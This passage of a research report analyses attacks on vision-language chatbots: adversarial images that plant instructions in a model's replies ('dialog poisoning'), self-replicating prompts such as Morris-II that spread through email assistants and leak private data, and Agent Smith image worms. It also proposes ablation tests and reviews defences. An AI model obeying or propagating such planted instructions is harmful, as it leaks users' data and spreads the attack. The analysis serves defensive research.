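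Such replies could make the planted answer more likely. A model that has already replied as if it had personal experience may be more likely to recommend a phone, even if no earlier reply names one. The research on self-conditioning makes this plausible, since the models in that research picked up a general tendency from their earlier replies and not just particular words. The paper doesn't show how the same model answers these questions with an unaltered picture, so some of the oddities may be unrelated to the perturbation.

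The experiment therefore shows that the image supplies the content of the planted answer, but it doesn't rule out that the replies also contribute. Schlarmann and Hein never removed the image or replaced the replies. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) later hid the image at the trigger question, and the original attack stopped working.

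### Compared with dialog poisoning

The attacks make different demands on the attacker and leave different traces in the conversation.

| | Dialog poisoning | Self-interpreting images | Visual memory injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | The instruction, in the first reply | Slanted answers | Nothing unusual until the trigger topic comes up |
| What the attacker optimises for | One reply containing an instruction | Dozens of slanted answers about one picture | A normal first answer and a planted later one, with histories of different lengths |
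| What the user has to ask | A first question close to the expected one | Any question about the picture | A question on the trigger topic |
| What should end the effect | Removing the poisoned reply, if the 2023 explanation is right | Removing the image, unless earlier answers sustain the slant | Removing the image |

A visual memory injection leaves a bad recommendation in the transcript but nothing that explains it, so an investigator would have to examine the picture itself. After dialog poisoning, by contrast, a reader can find the instruction in the transcript and see why the model changed its behaviour.

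In return, dialog poisoning makes the optimisation easier. The attacker optimises the image to produce only one sentence, and the model then generates pirate-style answers about the season, the weather or anything else the user brings up. Zhang and colleagues needed example answers for every picture and every slant, and one to three and a half hours of computing per image. Schlarmann and Hein had to decide in advance what the user would ask about. Without an instruction in the reply, an image meant to change all later answers on all topics, as the pirate instruction is, would presumably need examples from many kinds of conversation.

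Dialog poisoning depends on the user's first question, but once the instruction is in the conversation history, it can affect any later answer. Visual memory injection works with different first questions but has no effect unless the user raises the topic the attack targets, so most people who upload the picture may never be harmed.

How an attack ends could in principle be used to tell whether the image or the chatbot's first reply sustained it. Ordinary chat software rarely makes this possible, because a sliding window or a new chat removes both together. Software that discards old images but keeps the replies does separate them, and should stop the original visual memory injection but not dialog poisoning.

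## Separating the effect of the image from the effect of the reply

Attention is a poor measure of how much the image and the poisoned reply each influence later answers. A better method is to remove them separately and compare the answers. Vision-language models attend less to an image as text accumulates after it, but this doesn't show that an adversarial image from turn 1 has little influence by turn 5, or that most of the influence comes from the reply.

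### How the image loses its share of attention

The weights that a model gives to the tokens in its context always add up to 1, so every new token takes some weight from the others. With n tokens in the context, the average weight is 1/n. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning*, use this average to explain why models lose track of images. If a model attended to all tokens equally, an image of L tokens would receive

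image's share = L / n

Suppose an image takes up 256 tokens, as in Gemma 3, and the first question takes up 44. Each further turn adds 300 tokens of text.

| Question | Tokens in the context | Image's average share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 85% |
| 2 | 600 | 43% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 17% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 9% |

Real models don't attend to all tokens equally, and the image could keep its share if the model concentrated on it more strongly as the text grew. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, derive a limit to this. Before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, each token has a positive score. The number of visual tokens is fixed and their scores are bounded, so their total can't exceed some value β. If text tokens score at least μ on average, then after t text tokens

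image's share ≤ β / (β + μt)

The ceiling falls roughly in proportion to 1/t once the text is long, if old text stays relevant. To test this, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe photographs in extreme detail, as if instructing a painter who could not see them. The image's share fell about as predicted and then levelled off. By then, the text's share was nearly 100 times the image's.

The decline is common, though its size varies. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, had eight models describe 500 photographs and compared the beginning of each description with its end. The image's share of attention fell by 53 to 80 percent in seven models and by 26 percent in the eighth, InstructBLIP, which condenses an image into 32 tokens.

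These figures come from single replies. The closest measurement of a decline over turns is in *Visual Multi-Agent System* by Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), who studied chains of AI agents that pass messages to one another about an image. With LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the average share of attention on the image fell from 0.165 at the first agent's turn to 0.099 at the tenth and 0.063 at the twentieth. A chat with one user may behave differently, because the user's questions can direct the model back to the image.

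A reminder about the image can reverse the decline. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, found that attention to the image fell to negligible levels during long reasoning. When they inserted a sentence telling the model to look back at the image, attention immediately rose sharply. If only the length of the text mattered, the added sentence should have slightly lowered the image's share of attention, so the content of the text also matters. In the 2023 demonstrations, the user often kept asking about the picture, which may have kept the model's attention on it.

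The same arithmetic applies to a poisoned reply. At the tenth question in the example above, a 20-token instruction from turn 1 would have an average share of 0.7 percent. Fading attention is therefore no reason to think the first reply outlasts the image. The reply route's one advantage is that later replies can repeat the instruction or copy its style. Huang and colleagues point out that a model can't regenerate visual tokens as it writes.

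### Taking the image away in the middle of an answer

Removing the image shows more directly whether a model still needs it. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They gave QVQ-72B-Preview, a large reasoning model, mathematical problems with pictures, excluding those it could solve without the picture. They cut its reasoning off at various points and had it continue from the text alone. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while removing it halfway through lowered accuracy only from 43.1 to 40.9 percent.

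Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, ran a similar test on eight models. They deleted all visual tokens from the KV cache after the model had written a fixed number of tokens. The table shows accuracy for two of the models on WeMath (mathematical problems) and LogicVista (visual logic puzzles).

| Image deleted after | Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | Qwen3-VL-8B, LogicVista | Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista |
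|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 64.60% | 34.38% | 27.90% |
| 100 tokens | 69.89% | 42.86% | 35.49% |
| 200 tokens | 71.67% | 49.11% | 45.98% |
| 300 tokens | 71.95% | 50.67% | 47.54% |
| Never | 72.30% | 50.89% | 51.56% |

The loss was usually small after 200 tokens, but the largest Qwen model still lost more than 5 points on LogicVista. These results broadly agree with the attention measurements.

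In both studies, however, the model was finishing its answer to a single question and could already have written down what it needed from the picture. A later question in a conversation may require new information from the picture. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) builds such a case from artificial scenes of coloured shapes. The user first asks which quarter of the picture contains a certain object, and then how many objects of a given colour are in that quarter. The first reply can be correct without mentioning any of the colours needed to answer the second question.

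When the researchers blocked the model's access to the image early in its second answer, accuracy fell. Blocking access after the model had written down the relevant colours had no observed effect. They also varied the first reply. If it listed the colours and shapes of the objects in that quarter, the model had almost no further need for the image. A reply of the same length that listed only the shapes did not have this effect.

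So the model's need for the image depended more on what the text already contained than on the position in the answer. Osaka and colleagues warn that when a model's attention to an image falls, cutting off access to the image does not necessarily do less harm.

### One dialog, replayed with parts unreadable

In *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiments for separating the effect of the image from that of the replies. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B process a dialog about a photograph, then replayed the dialog with some KV cache entries made unreadable: those for part of the image, the whole image, the model's earlier replies, or the image and the replies together. The unreadable entries kept their places in the sequence, so its length did not change.

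The researchers also used teacher forcing, which kept the text of all later turns identical in every version, so any change in the model's predictions could come only from what it could no longer read. They measured the loss on the correct answer, which is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability.

They first tested whether attention predicts which parts of an image will be useful later. They divided each image into 16 regions and ranked these by how much attention each received during the first question. They then ranked the regions by how much the loss over the remaining turns rose when each one alone was made unreadable. The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Over 200 dialogs it averaged −0.103, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.147 to −0.048, so attention predicted later usefulness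 slightly worse than chance.

Choosing several regions at once gave the same result. Later answers were worse when the model kept the half of the picture that had received the most attention than when it kept a random half. One reason is that attention often gathered at a fixed place in the sequence. The first region received the most attention in 152 of the 200 dialogs, and when the researchers flipped the picture, the peak tended to stay in the same position instead of following the content. Making these peaks unreadable improved the later answers. A second model, Idefics3-8B, had an average correlation of −0.263.

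This test compares how much attention different regions of an image get during the first question with how useful those regions are in later turns. It shows that a model can attend strongly to regions that don't help it and weakly to regions it will need later. It doesn't measure whether an image that gets a small total share of attention at turn 5 has a small effect on that turn's answer.

Making the whole image unreadable raised the loss by 0.322 on average across 2,064 dialogs. It lowered the loss in about a quarter of them, so in those dialogs the image was on balance a distraction. An image's importance later on evidently depends a great deal on the conversation.

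### An interaction between two sources

To compare the image with the earlier replies, Chen and colleagues used four versions of the same dialog. The model could read both sources, only the replies, only the image, or neither. From the four losses, they calculated

interaction = L(neither) − L(replies only) − L(image only) + L(both)

The interaction is the increase in loss from removing both the image and the replies, minus the sum of the increases from removing each alone. It should be zero if the two provide separate information. If they provide the same information, removing one raises the loss only a little because the model can still use the other, but removing both raises it a lot. A positive interaction therefore indicates redundancy, while a negative one means that removing both raises the loss by less than the sum.

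At successive points in the dialogs, the interactions for the next answer were +0.164, +0.049 and −0.115, so the overlap between the image and the replies did not grow with every reply. A positive interaction also doesn't show which information they share. The comparison is harder to interpret because these dialogs also included a caption of the photograph that remained readable throughout.

### Facts that a reply states or leaves out

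Chen and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 80 images. Each image contained two facts, and the model's earlier reply stated only one of them. For comparison, they wrote conversation histories of the same length in which the reply stated only the other fact. They then asked the model about each fact, with and without access to the image.

Answers were scored by a margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to a wrong alternative. The margin was adjusted using invented words as a comparison that did not depend on the image. It fell by 1.778 when the model had no access to the image, so the questions did require visual information.

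Stating a fact in the reply raised the margin by 3.874 when the image was unreadable. If the margin uses natural logarithms, as the paper's losses do, this multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 48. Stating the fact also reduced the later benefit of the image by 2.215, with a reduction for 79 of the 80 images.

When a fact was left unstated, having seen the image earlier did not reliably help the model later. The estimated effect was −0.177 (confidence interval −0.321 to −0.035), whereas a benefit would have been positive. Idefics3-8B showed the same overall pattern. In a follow-up, the model wrote its own descriptions instead of receiving prepared ones, and the facts it happened to mention were again available without the image.

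Other experiments show that text positions can carry some information from an image beyond the words themselves. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) tested 14 models on several questions about one image. Blocking the earlier questions from attending to the image lowered accuracy on later questions in every model, although the wording stayed the same and the later questions could still access the image. The stored results for the earlier questions seem to have helped the models locate things in an image they could still read. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that such traces can't reliably replace the image when it is gone.

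If instructions behave like stated facts, a poisoned reply should keep working after the image has become unreadable. But Chen and colleagues studied only facts, in dialogs that nobody had attacked. Their result, like the one about false descriptions of photographs, may not carry over to instructions. An attacker could also optimise an image to leave stronger traces in the stored results than an ordinary photograph does.

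### What low attention shows

A low attention share means that the model gives the visual tokens little weight, on average, at a particular moment. The answer may still depend on the image, because a few parts of the network may attend to it strongly even when the average is low. The size of the image's effect also depends on the value vectors that the attention weights multiply. And the image may have influenced the stored results for earlier text, which the model can still use.

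Attention is an especially weak guide to an adversarial image's influence, because the attacker optimises the pixels for their effect on the answer. Visual memory injection showed that an image can still determine which stock the model recommends after thousands of tokens of text, when the image's average share of attention may be very small.

Removing the image is a better test, but it can also mislead. Osaka and colleagues note that if accuracy stays the same, the model may have used the image before and switched to another source when it lost access. If a chatbot keeps talking like a pirate without the adversarial image, the image isn't necessary at that point, but it may have had an effect while it was there. To find out whether it did, we also have to remove the reply.

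### A proposed test for dialog poisoning

The four-way comparison could be adapted to dialog poisoning. The following design is a proposal, and all the obedience rates in it are invented.

An experimenter would collect conversations in which an adversarial image has produced a poisoned reply, then have the model answer an ordinary second question under four conditions. The image is either readable or unreadable, and the first reply is either the poisoned one or a neutral description of the same length. The obedience rate is the percentage of second answers that follow the attacker's instruction, for example by talking like a pirate.

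| | Poisoned reply kept | Neutral reply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Image readable | 80% | 15% |
| Image unreadable | 70% | 2% |

The 2 percent in the last cell is a baseline for answers that look obedient by chance or because of a scoring mistake. The effects follow by subtraction:

- The poisoned reply raises obedience by 68 points when the image is unreadable (70 − 2) and by 65 points when it is readable (80 − 15).
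- The image raises obedience by 13 points with the neutral reply (15 − 2) and by 10 points with the poisoned one (80 − 70).
- The interaction is 80 − 70 − 15 + 2 = −3 points.

If the two effects simply added up, obedience with both sources would be 2 + 68 + 13 = 83 percent. The observed rate is 80 percent, and the difference is the −3. In this example, the reply raises obedience much more than the image does, and their effects hardly overlap.

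Redundancy gives a negative interaction here but a positive one in Chen and colleagues' audit, although the formula is the same. The sign differs because they measured loss, which rises when a source is missing, while obedience, the measure used here, falls.

With 200 independent conversations in each cell, the interaction's standard error would be about 5 points, so an interaction of −3 points could easily be due to chance. The experimenter would need roughly 2,300 conversations per cell for −3 to be two standard errors from zero. Far fewer would be enough to detect the 68-point effect of the reply.

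The next table compares this result with other possible patterns.

| Pattern | Both | Reply only | Image only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply does most of the steering | 80% | 70% | 15% | 2% | −3 |
| The image does most of the steering | 80% | 15% | 70% | 2% | −3 |
| Either is enough | 80% | 80% | 80% | 2% | −78 |
| Both are necessary | 80% | 5% | 5% | 2% | +72 |

The first pattern would support Bagdasaryan and colleagues' explanation, in which the image has to work only once. In the second, the image would steer the answers directly, and the announcement in the reply would be little more than a side effect. The interaction is −3 in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them on its own.

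The third pattern, full redundancy, shows why all four conditions are necessary. An experimenter who only removed the image or only replaced the reply would find no change, and might conclude that the altered part had no effect. That would be wrong, because obedience collapses when the image is removed and the reply is replaced together.

In the fourth pattern, the model follows the poisoned reply only while the adversarial image is readable, so removing either the reply or the image would stop the attack. This could happen if the perturbation makes the model more likely to follow the instruction but doesn't produce pirate speech on its own.

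The obedience rate can't exceed 100 percent, so two strong effects will look partly redundant even if they work independently. In the third pattern, simple addition would give 158 percent. An experimenter could reduce this problem by also measuring, on a logarithmic scale, the probability the model assigns to an obedient answer, or by using images and instructions that work less often.

### What counts as an unreadable image

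An experimenter can make the image unreadable in two ways, which test slightly different things. One is to hide the visual tokens but keep the stored results for the poisoned reply, which the model computed while it could still read the image. The other is to remove the image and reprocess all the later text without it.

Osaka and colleagues' results suggest that the choice can matter. They replayed the first 64 tokens of an answer with and without access to the image while the model processed the question, then blocked the image for the rest of the answer. When the 64 tokens had been written by a model with access to the image, blocking it lowered accuracy by 6 points if the image had been accessible during the question and by 14 points if it had not. How much the model still needed the image therefore depended on what it had been able to read beforehand, even though the visible words were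 the same.

For the reply-only condition, the experimenter should therefore process the poisoned reply again without the image, so that only its words can carry the instruction. Repeating the test with the original stored results would show whether they carry anything beyond the words. If the chatbot obeyed the instruction 70 percent of the time with the text alone and 78 percent with the original results, the extra 8 points would come from traces that a reader of the conversation could not see.

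### A clean image and a user's instruction

If the model can't read the image, its answer to a question such as what season the picture shows may be odd for reasons unrelated to the attack. A useful control is to put the poisoned reply into a chat with the clean image, the same photograph without the perturbation. The model could then answer normally, and the text of the reply would be the only thing left from the attacker.

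If obedience stayed near 80 percent with the clean image, the perturbation would have no further effect once the reply existed. A clearly lower rate would mean the perturbation was still contributing to obedience at turn 2. If obedience were much higher with the clean image than with no readable image, the missing photograph would have disturbed the model, and the experimenter should rely on the clean image instead.

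Osaka and colleagues used a related technique in their counting task, replacing the stored results for one image with those for another in which some objects had different colours. The replacement shifted the model's answers towards the count in the substituted image only if it was made before the model had written down the relevant colours. Swapping the adversarial image for the clean one at different turns could similarly show when the perturbation stops influencing the answers.

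A further control places the sentence from the poisoned reply in a user turn, with the clean image and a neutral first reply. This tests whether it matters that the instruction appears to come from the model itself. If the model obeyed equally often in both positions, it would be following text in its context regardless of the speaker, and its own reply would matter only as a way of getting the text there. A higher rate of obedience for the assistant's turn would suggest that the model is sticking to its own stated intention. A lower rate would mean that the assistant's turn has less authority, as it should under OpenAI's ranking of instructions.

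The wording complicates this comparison. A promise to talk like a pirate is natural in a reply, but in a user's message it would describe what the user plans to do. A fair test would try both a promise and a request in each position. Otherwise the experimenter could mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the speaker. This is a serious possibility because Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh role markers.

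### Deleting the first poisoned reply

The tests so far cover only the second answer, when the history contains one earlier reply, so they can't show whether the steering reinforces itself.

*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* attributes part of its results to a "self-reinforcing dialogue history". With the history available, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture rose from about 26 percent to between 30 and 32 percent in the first third of the conversation, then levelled off near 30. Without the history, the share stayed lower. But the comparison removed all the earlier text at once, so the first mistakes alone could have caused the difference. The plateau suggests that if mistakes did reinforce one another, the effect soon stopped growing.

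For dialog poisoning, the experimenter could let the attack run for several turns and then replace the first poisoned reply and the adversarial image. Suppose the model's first reply includes a statement that it will talk like a pirate, and its replies at turns 2 to 5 are in pirate speech. Before the sixth question, the experimenter replaces the first reply with the neutral description and the adversarial image with the clean one. The model then processes the whole history again, so the stored results for turns 2 to 5 no longer contain traces of the replaced material. The attack can now affect the sixth reply only through the text of those four replies.

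If the sixth answer returns to ordinary speech, the later replies were not enough to sustain the steering, which had persisted only because the first reply or the image remained in the context. If the model still uses pirate speech about as often as before, the later replies can sustain the steering without the first reply or the image. A rate in between would mean that they can partly sustain it.

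The adversarial image must be removed for this test, because it might sustain the pirate speech even after the first reply is gone. The experimenter should also run a version in which neutral answers replace the replies from turns 2 to 5 as well as the first. Obedience should then fall to the baseline. If it doesn't, something in the user's questions or the scoring is producing the apparent effect.

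If the effect survives when the first poisoned reply is deleted, the later replies can sustain it on their own, but they might add nothing when the first reply is present. To test this, the experimenter could keep the first reply and replace only the later ones with neutral answers. If the chatbot then obeyed less, that would show that the later replies had been strengthening the effect.

Making the deletion after one, two and four pirate replies would show whether the steering becomes harder to stop as the conversation continues. If the model still talks like a pirate after the deletion, the experimenter could then remove any later sentences that repeat the instruction and leave the pirate style unchanged. If the model keeps talking like a pirate even then, that would suggest it is imitating the style of its earlier replies. If it returns to ordinary speech, that would mean the repeated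 instruction was causing the pirate talk.

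## Instructions that make a model repeat them

Deleting the first poisoned reply may not remove the attacker's instruction from the conversation if later replies repeat it. The model could repeat it unprompted, for instance by announcing again that it will talk like a pirate. An attacker could also include a request to repeat the instruction. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) tests instructions of this kind on email assistants and calls the attack Morris-II, after a program that spread itself across the early internet in 1988.

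### What a self-replicating prompt contains

A self-replicating prompt is an instruction that makes a model copy the instruction into its output. In the definition by Cohen and colleagues, it has three parts: text that gets past the model's safeguards (j), a request to copy (r) and a harmful task (m). For a model G, the definition is

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

where pre and suf are ordinary text and p₂ is the result of the harmful task. The sequence j ‖ r ‖ m appears on both sides, so the output can have the same effect on the next model that receives it. The copy has to include r. If the model copies the harmful task but leaves out the request to copy, the next model may carry out the task once, but the chain will probably end there.

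In the dialog poisoning that Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe, the model writes the instruction only once, whereas a self-replicating prompt would make it write a new copy in each reply.

### From one mailbox to the next

The email assistants in the study use retrieval-augmented generation. Each assistant keeps old emails in a database. When the user wants a new email written, the assistant looks up the most similar old ones and gives them to the model as background.

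Suppose an attacker emails Ana a self-replicating prompt, and her assistant stores the email. A week later, Ana asks the assistant to draft an email to Ben, and it retrieves the attacker's email along with some others. The model follows the prompt, so the draft contains private details from Ana's emails and a copy of the prompt. If Ana sends the draft, Ben's assistant stores it too, and the same can happen when Ben writes to someone else.

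If the attacker's email were only stored, it could still corrupt Ana's drafts whenever her assistant retrieved it. Ben would receive Ana's private details but not the instruction, so his assistant would work normally. When the assistant also copies the instruction into its drafts, the attack can spread to assistants that never received the original email.

For the revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues built their own email assistant on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave it public emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, with a separate database of 100 emails for each of 20 employees. They added the attacker's email to each database and had the model write 1,000 emails in each of three ways: from a subject line, by expanding a short draft, and in reply to a received email.

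An attempt counted as a success if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email and the model copied the prompt and disclosed private data. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time, about 20 percent of the replies and expanded drafts met all three conditions. According to the paper, the worm would therefore reach a new victim with every fifth email. This assumes that the recipient uses a similar assistant and that the sender doesn't notice the strange text in the draft.

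A second test followed the prompt through chains of 20 employees, with each output becoming the next employee's incoming email. The researchers always included that email in the model's input, so retrieval could not fail. Copying and disclosure together succeeded more than 90 percent of the time up to the 11th step, then fell to between 40 and 80 percent by the 20th, depending on how many other emails the model received. With 10 emails in the input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro ended at 64 percent.

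Cohen and colleagues attribute the late decline to randomness in the model's output. But if each step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the chain, a success rate above 90 percent after 11 steps would imply a rate above 80 percent after 20. Copying therefore seems to have become less reliable as the chain went on, perhaps because small errors accumulated. The measure counts only exact copies, but a slightly altered prompt might still work.

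At every step, the model received only the latest copy of the instruction. This setup resembles the proposed deletion test for chats, in which the original instruction has been removed and only copies remain. The chain test shows that a model can keep copying a text instruction for many steps after the original is gone. In a chat that keeps its whole history, the instruction would reach the model without having to be retrieved.

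Long inputs may still interfere with copying. In a smaller text test in the first version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues found that an older model, Gemini Pro, copied the prompt and disclosed data every time when its input contained 5 to 15 emails. With 35 to 50 emails, it did so at most 30 percent of the time.

### The image version of Morris-II

The first version of the paper also describes an attack that uses an adversarial image and works differently from the retrieval attack. It targets an email assistant that uses LLaVA-7B to decide whether to answer, forward or discard each incoming message. The researchers took a real advertisement that LLaVA had classified as spam and altered its picture with an extension of the 2023 method. LLaVA then classified the email as one to forward, and the assistant forwarded it with the picture attached.

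The researchers first tested how much text an image can force LLaVA to write. They tried to embed passages of 1 to 64 tokens in ten pictures and had the model respond ten times to each of the 70 combinations. The success rate fell as the passages became longer. This matters for dialog poisoning because asking the model to repeat an instruction makes the instruction longer.

The researchers then measured which correspondents the assistant would forward the email to. They gave LLaVA eight real emails from one author's account and had it choose which of the correspondents might be interested. Over 80 runs, it chose those in the first three positions less than 34 percent of the time and those in the last five more than half the time. The paper gives no rate of spread for the image attack, on the grounds that an email classified for forwarding is certain to spread.

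Cohen and colleagues describe the picture as containing a self-replicating prompt, but LLaVA output only a classification and some email text, with no instruction to copy anything. The email program copied the image by forwarding the attachment, so this version shows an image spreading rather than a model repeating an instruction.

The test does include a small conversation, in which the assistant sends LLaVA five requests in one session. The last request is to add addresses to the answer LLaVA built earlier, so the forced classification carries over into the final output, but only because the program asks the model to reuse it.

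Both versions of Morris-II ran in test environments. To avoid releasing a worm, the researchers wrote the email programs themselves instead of attacking existing products.

### Agents that pass on the image

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied the spread of an adversarial image on a much larger scale. They simulated up to a million LLaVA-1.5 agents that chat in random pairs. In each round, one agent in each pair chooses a picture from its album and asks its partner a question about it. The partner answers and adds the picture to its own album. Each agent's album holds the ten most recent pictures, and a separate text history holds its last three exchanges.

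The researchers optimised one image so that agents would select it from their albums, ask a harmful question when they saw it, and give a harmful answer. The model doesn't have to reproduce the image, because the software sends it along with the question. If c is the share of agents carrying the image, the paper approximates its growth as

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

where β is the chance that a carrier passes the image on when it asks a question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The image spreads if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise.

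In a run with a million agents, almost all had produced the harmful text after 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's summary describes an attack that starts with one agent, but the researchers started this run with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time. By their formula, starting with one agent would take about 14 more rounds if every carrier passed the image on and none lost it.

The attack relied more on the agents' picture albums than on their text histories. In simulations with 256 agents and pixel changes of at most 8/255, 85 percent of agents were producing the harmful text at round 16. Reducing the album from ten pictures to two lowered this to 44 percent, while extending the text history from three exchanges to 15 lowered it only to 78 percent.

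For comparison, Gu and colleagues gave an agent a written prompt designed to persuade agents to produce harmful content and spread it. The prompt infected no agents. The agents ran on LLaVA, which often ignores written instructions, so this result doesn't show that text spreads badly in general. Morris-II spread by text, but through more capable models.

### What has to survive

The text version of Morris-II corresponds to the reply route in a chat, and Agent Smith to the image route.

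| | Morris-II, text version | Agent Smith |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads | An instruction in the model's output | An image file |
| What makes the copy | The model | The software around the model |
| What has to survive | The instruction's meaning, including the request to copy | The perturbation and its effect on the model |
| What can stop it | An omission or a rewording that loses the request | Image processing, or newer pictures that push the image out |

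A text instruction can survive rewording if its meaning stays intact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an agent running gpt-oss-120b that had stored an instruction from an infected document in its memory. When asked only for a plain summary of support tickets, the agent wrote the substance of the instruction into the new document. The attacker's server later expanded the text but did not supply the harmful goal.

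In some of Gu and colleagues' unsuccessful runs, which used smaller perturbations, the image kept spreading unchanged but the agents stopped producing the exact harmful text. The researchers suggest that the agents' newer conversations differed too much from those used to optimise the image. Random resizing, mirroring and JPEG compression made the attack less steady but did not stop it, although the researchers had prepared the image for these changes and used larger perturbations in those tests.

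In a single chat, the model doesn't have to copy the image as long as the software keeps it in the history. Once the software drops the image, the model can't restore it but can write an instruction again.

### A chat that keeps three turns

Suppose a chatbot has a sliding window of three turns, and an adversarial image at turn 1 makes the model write an instruction in its first reply, y₁. The table compares how many copies of the instruction the model receives in later turns if only y₁ states it and if every reply repeats it.

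| Turn | Earlier replies in the input | Copies if stated once | Copies if always restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | y₁ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | y₁, y₂ | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | y₁, y₂, y₃ | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | y₂, y₃, y₄ | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | y₃, y₄, y₅ | 0 | 3 |

At turn 5, the image and the first poisoned reply both drop out of the model's input. An instruction stated only in that reply is then gone, even if y₂ to y₄ still show its style. But if those three replies restated the instruction, the model still receives three copies of it, and the steering reinforces itself.

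A longer conversation history helps the instruction survive when the model occasionally fails to repeat it. Consider a hypothetical model that repeats the instruction with a probability of 80 percent whenever its input contains at least one copy. If the chatbot kept only the last turn, a single omission would end the chain, and the instruction would have about a 1 percent chance of lasting through turn 20. If it kept the last three turns, the instruction would disappear only after three omissions in a row, and its chance of lasting that long would be about 89 percent.

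An incomplete copy of the instructions would last only a little longer than the original. If y₄ repeats the order to talk like a pirate but not the request to repeat it, the model receives that order at turns 5, 6 and 7 but not afterwards.

Repetition makes the attack easier to notice. A user might overlook one odd sentence in the first reply, but is unlikely to overlook it in every reply.

None of these experiments shows an adversarial image starting such a chain in a chat. The 2023 images planted instructions about style or content, and the paper reports no test of an instruction that asks the model to repeat it. In the image version of Morris-II and in Agent Smith, the software passed on the image. Someone else may have tried the combination, but the separate results don't show that it would work. The image attacks used LLaVA and similar open models, which often fail to follow written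 instructions. The long chains of text copies came from Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o mini, which received no adversarial images in those tests.

### Where classifications place dialog poisoning

Security researchers have begun to sort such attacks by how long they last and how they spread. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) defines recursive injection as an attack in which a first injection makes an AI system generate further prompts that compromise it. Dialog poisoning fits this definition because the image makes the model write an instruction to itself. The paper lists worms such as Morris-II separately because they spread between systems.

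*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) defines persistence more narrowly than this report has so far, requiring malicious instructions to survive beyond a single response and across sessions. It distinguishes instructions that return only when the software retrieves a stored document, as in Morris-II, from those in a chatbot's long-term memory, which affect every later conversation. A poisoned reply normally meets only the first half of the definition, because a new chat starts without it. The paper's table of 36 attacks doesn't include the 2023 image attack, but it labels one entry "session-scoped", the label that would best suit dialog poisoning.

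The distinction is hard to apply. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) says earlier worms, including Morris-II, do not persist across sessions, whereas Brodt and colleagues count Morris-II's email database as a form of persistence. *AgentWorm* (2026) also treats such attacks as temporary, because they stop once the software no longer retrieves the infected message.

MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, has a category that fits dialog poisoning more closely, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. It divides attacks into those that store instructions in an agent's memory and those that rely on earlier messages in a conversation. The second group has its own entry, *Thread*, which covers instructions that change a model's behaviour for the rest of a chat. According to the entry, larger context windows let such instructions last longer. But in a chatbot that keeps only three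 turns, an instruction stated once would disappear well before the chat ended.

An instruction that later replies restate would also fall under MITRE's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, which covers prompts that make a model reproduce them in its output. The entry mentions both spread to other models and persistence on one system, so it doesn't distinguish a worm from an instruction that a model keeps repeating within one chat. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes the mechanism more closely. In Matsuoka's analysis, an injected instruction normally ends with the context it entered, unless something copies it into memory, configuration, output or another agent, and dialog poisoning copies it into output.

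## Defences that check, shorten or drop the model's earlier replies

A poisoned reply can influence later answers only if the chatbot feeds it back to the model. A chatbot could leave out earlier replies, but users often refer to them, and answers may get worse without them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse they get. Its conversations involved no images and no attacker, so it doesn't show how well this defence would protect against poisoned replies.

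### Five versions of the same conversation

The researchers took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. From the second round on, models answered each user message with five different amounts of history:

- Full history: all earlier user messages and replies.
- Replies omitted: all earlier user messages, with a short placeholder where each reply had been.
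- One-sentence summaries: all earlier user messages, with each reply condensed to one sentence by the model under test.
- Last exchange only: the previous user message and the reply to it.
- Everything deleted: only the new message.

The four models were Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 compared each answer based on a reduced history with the answer based on the full history, and chose a winner or a tie separately for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these verdicts and agreed with 74 of those on quality.

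The table shows for how many of the four models a reduced history did about as well as the full one or better.

| History | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replies omitted | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Everything deleted | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

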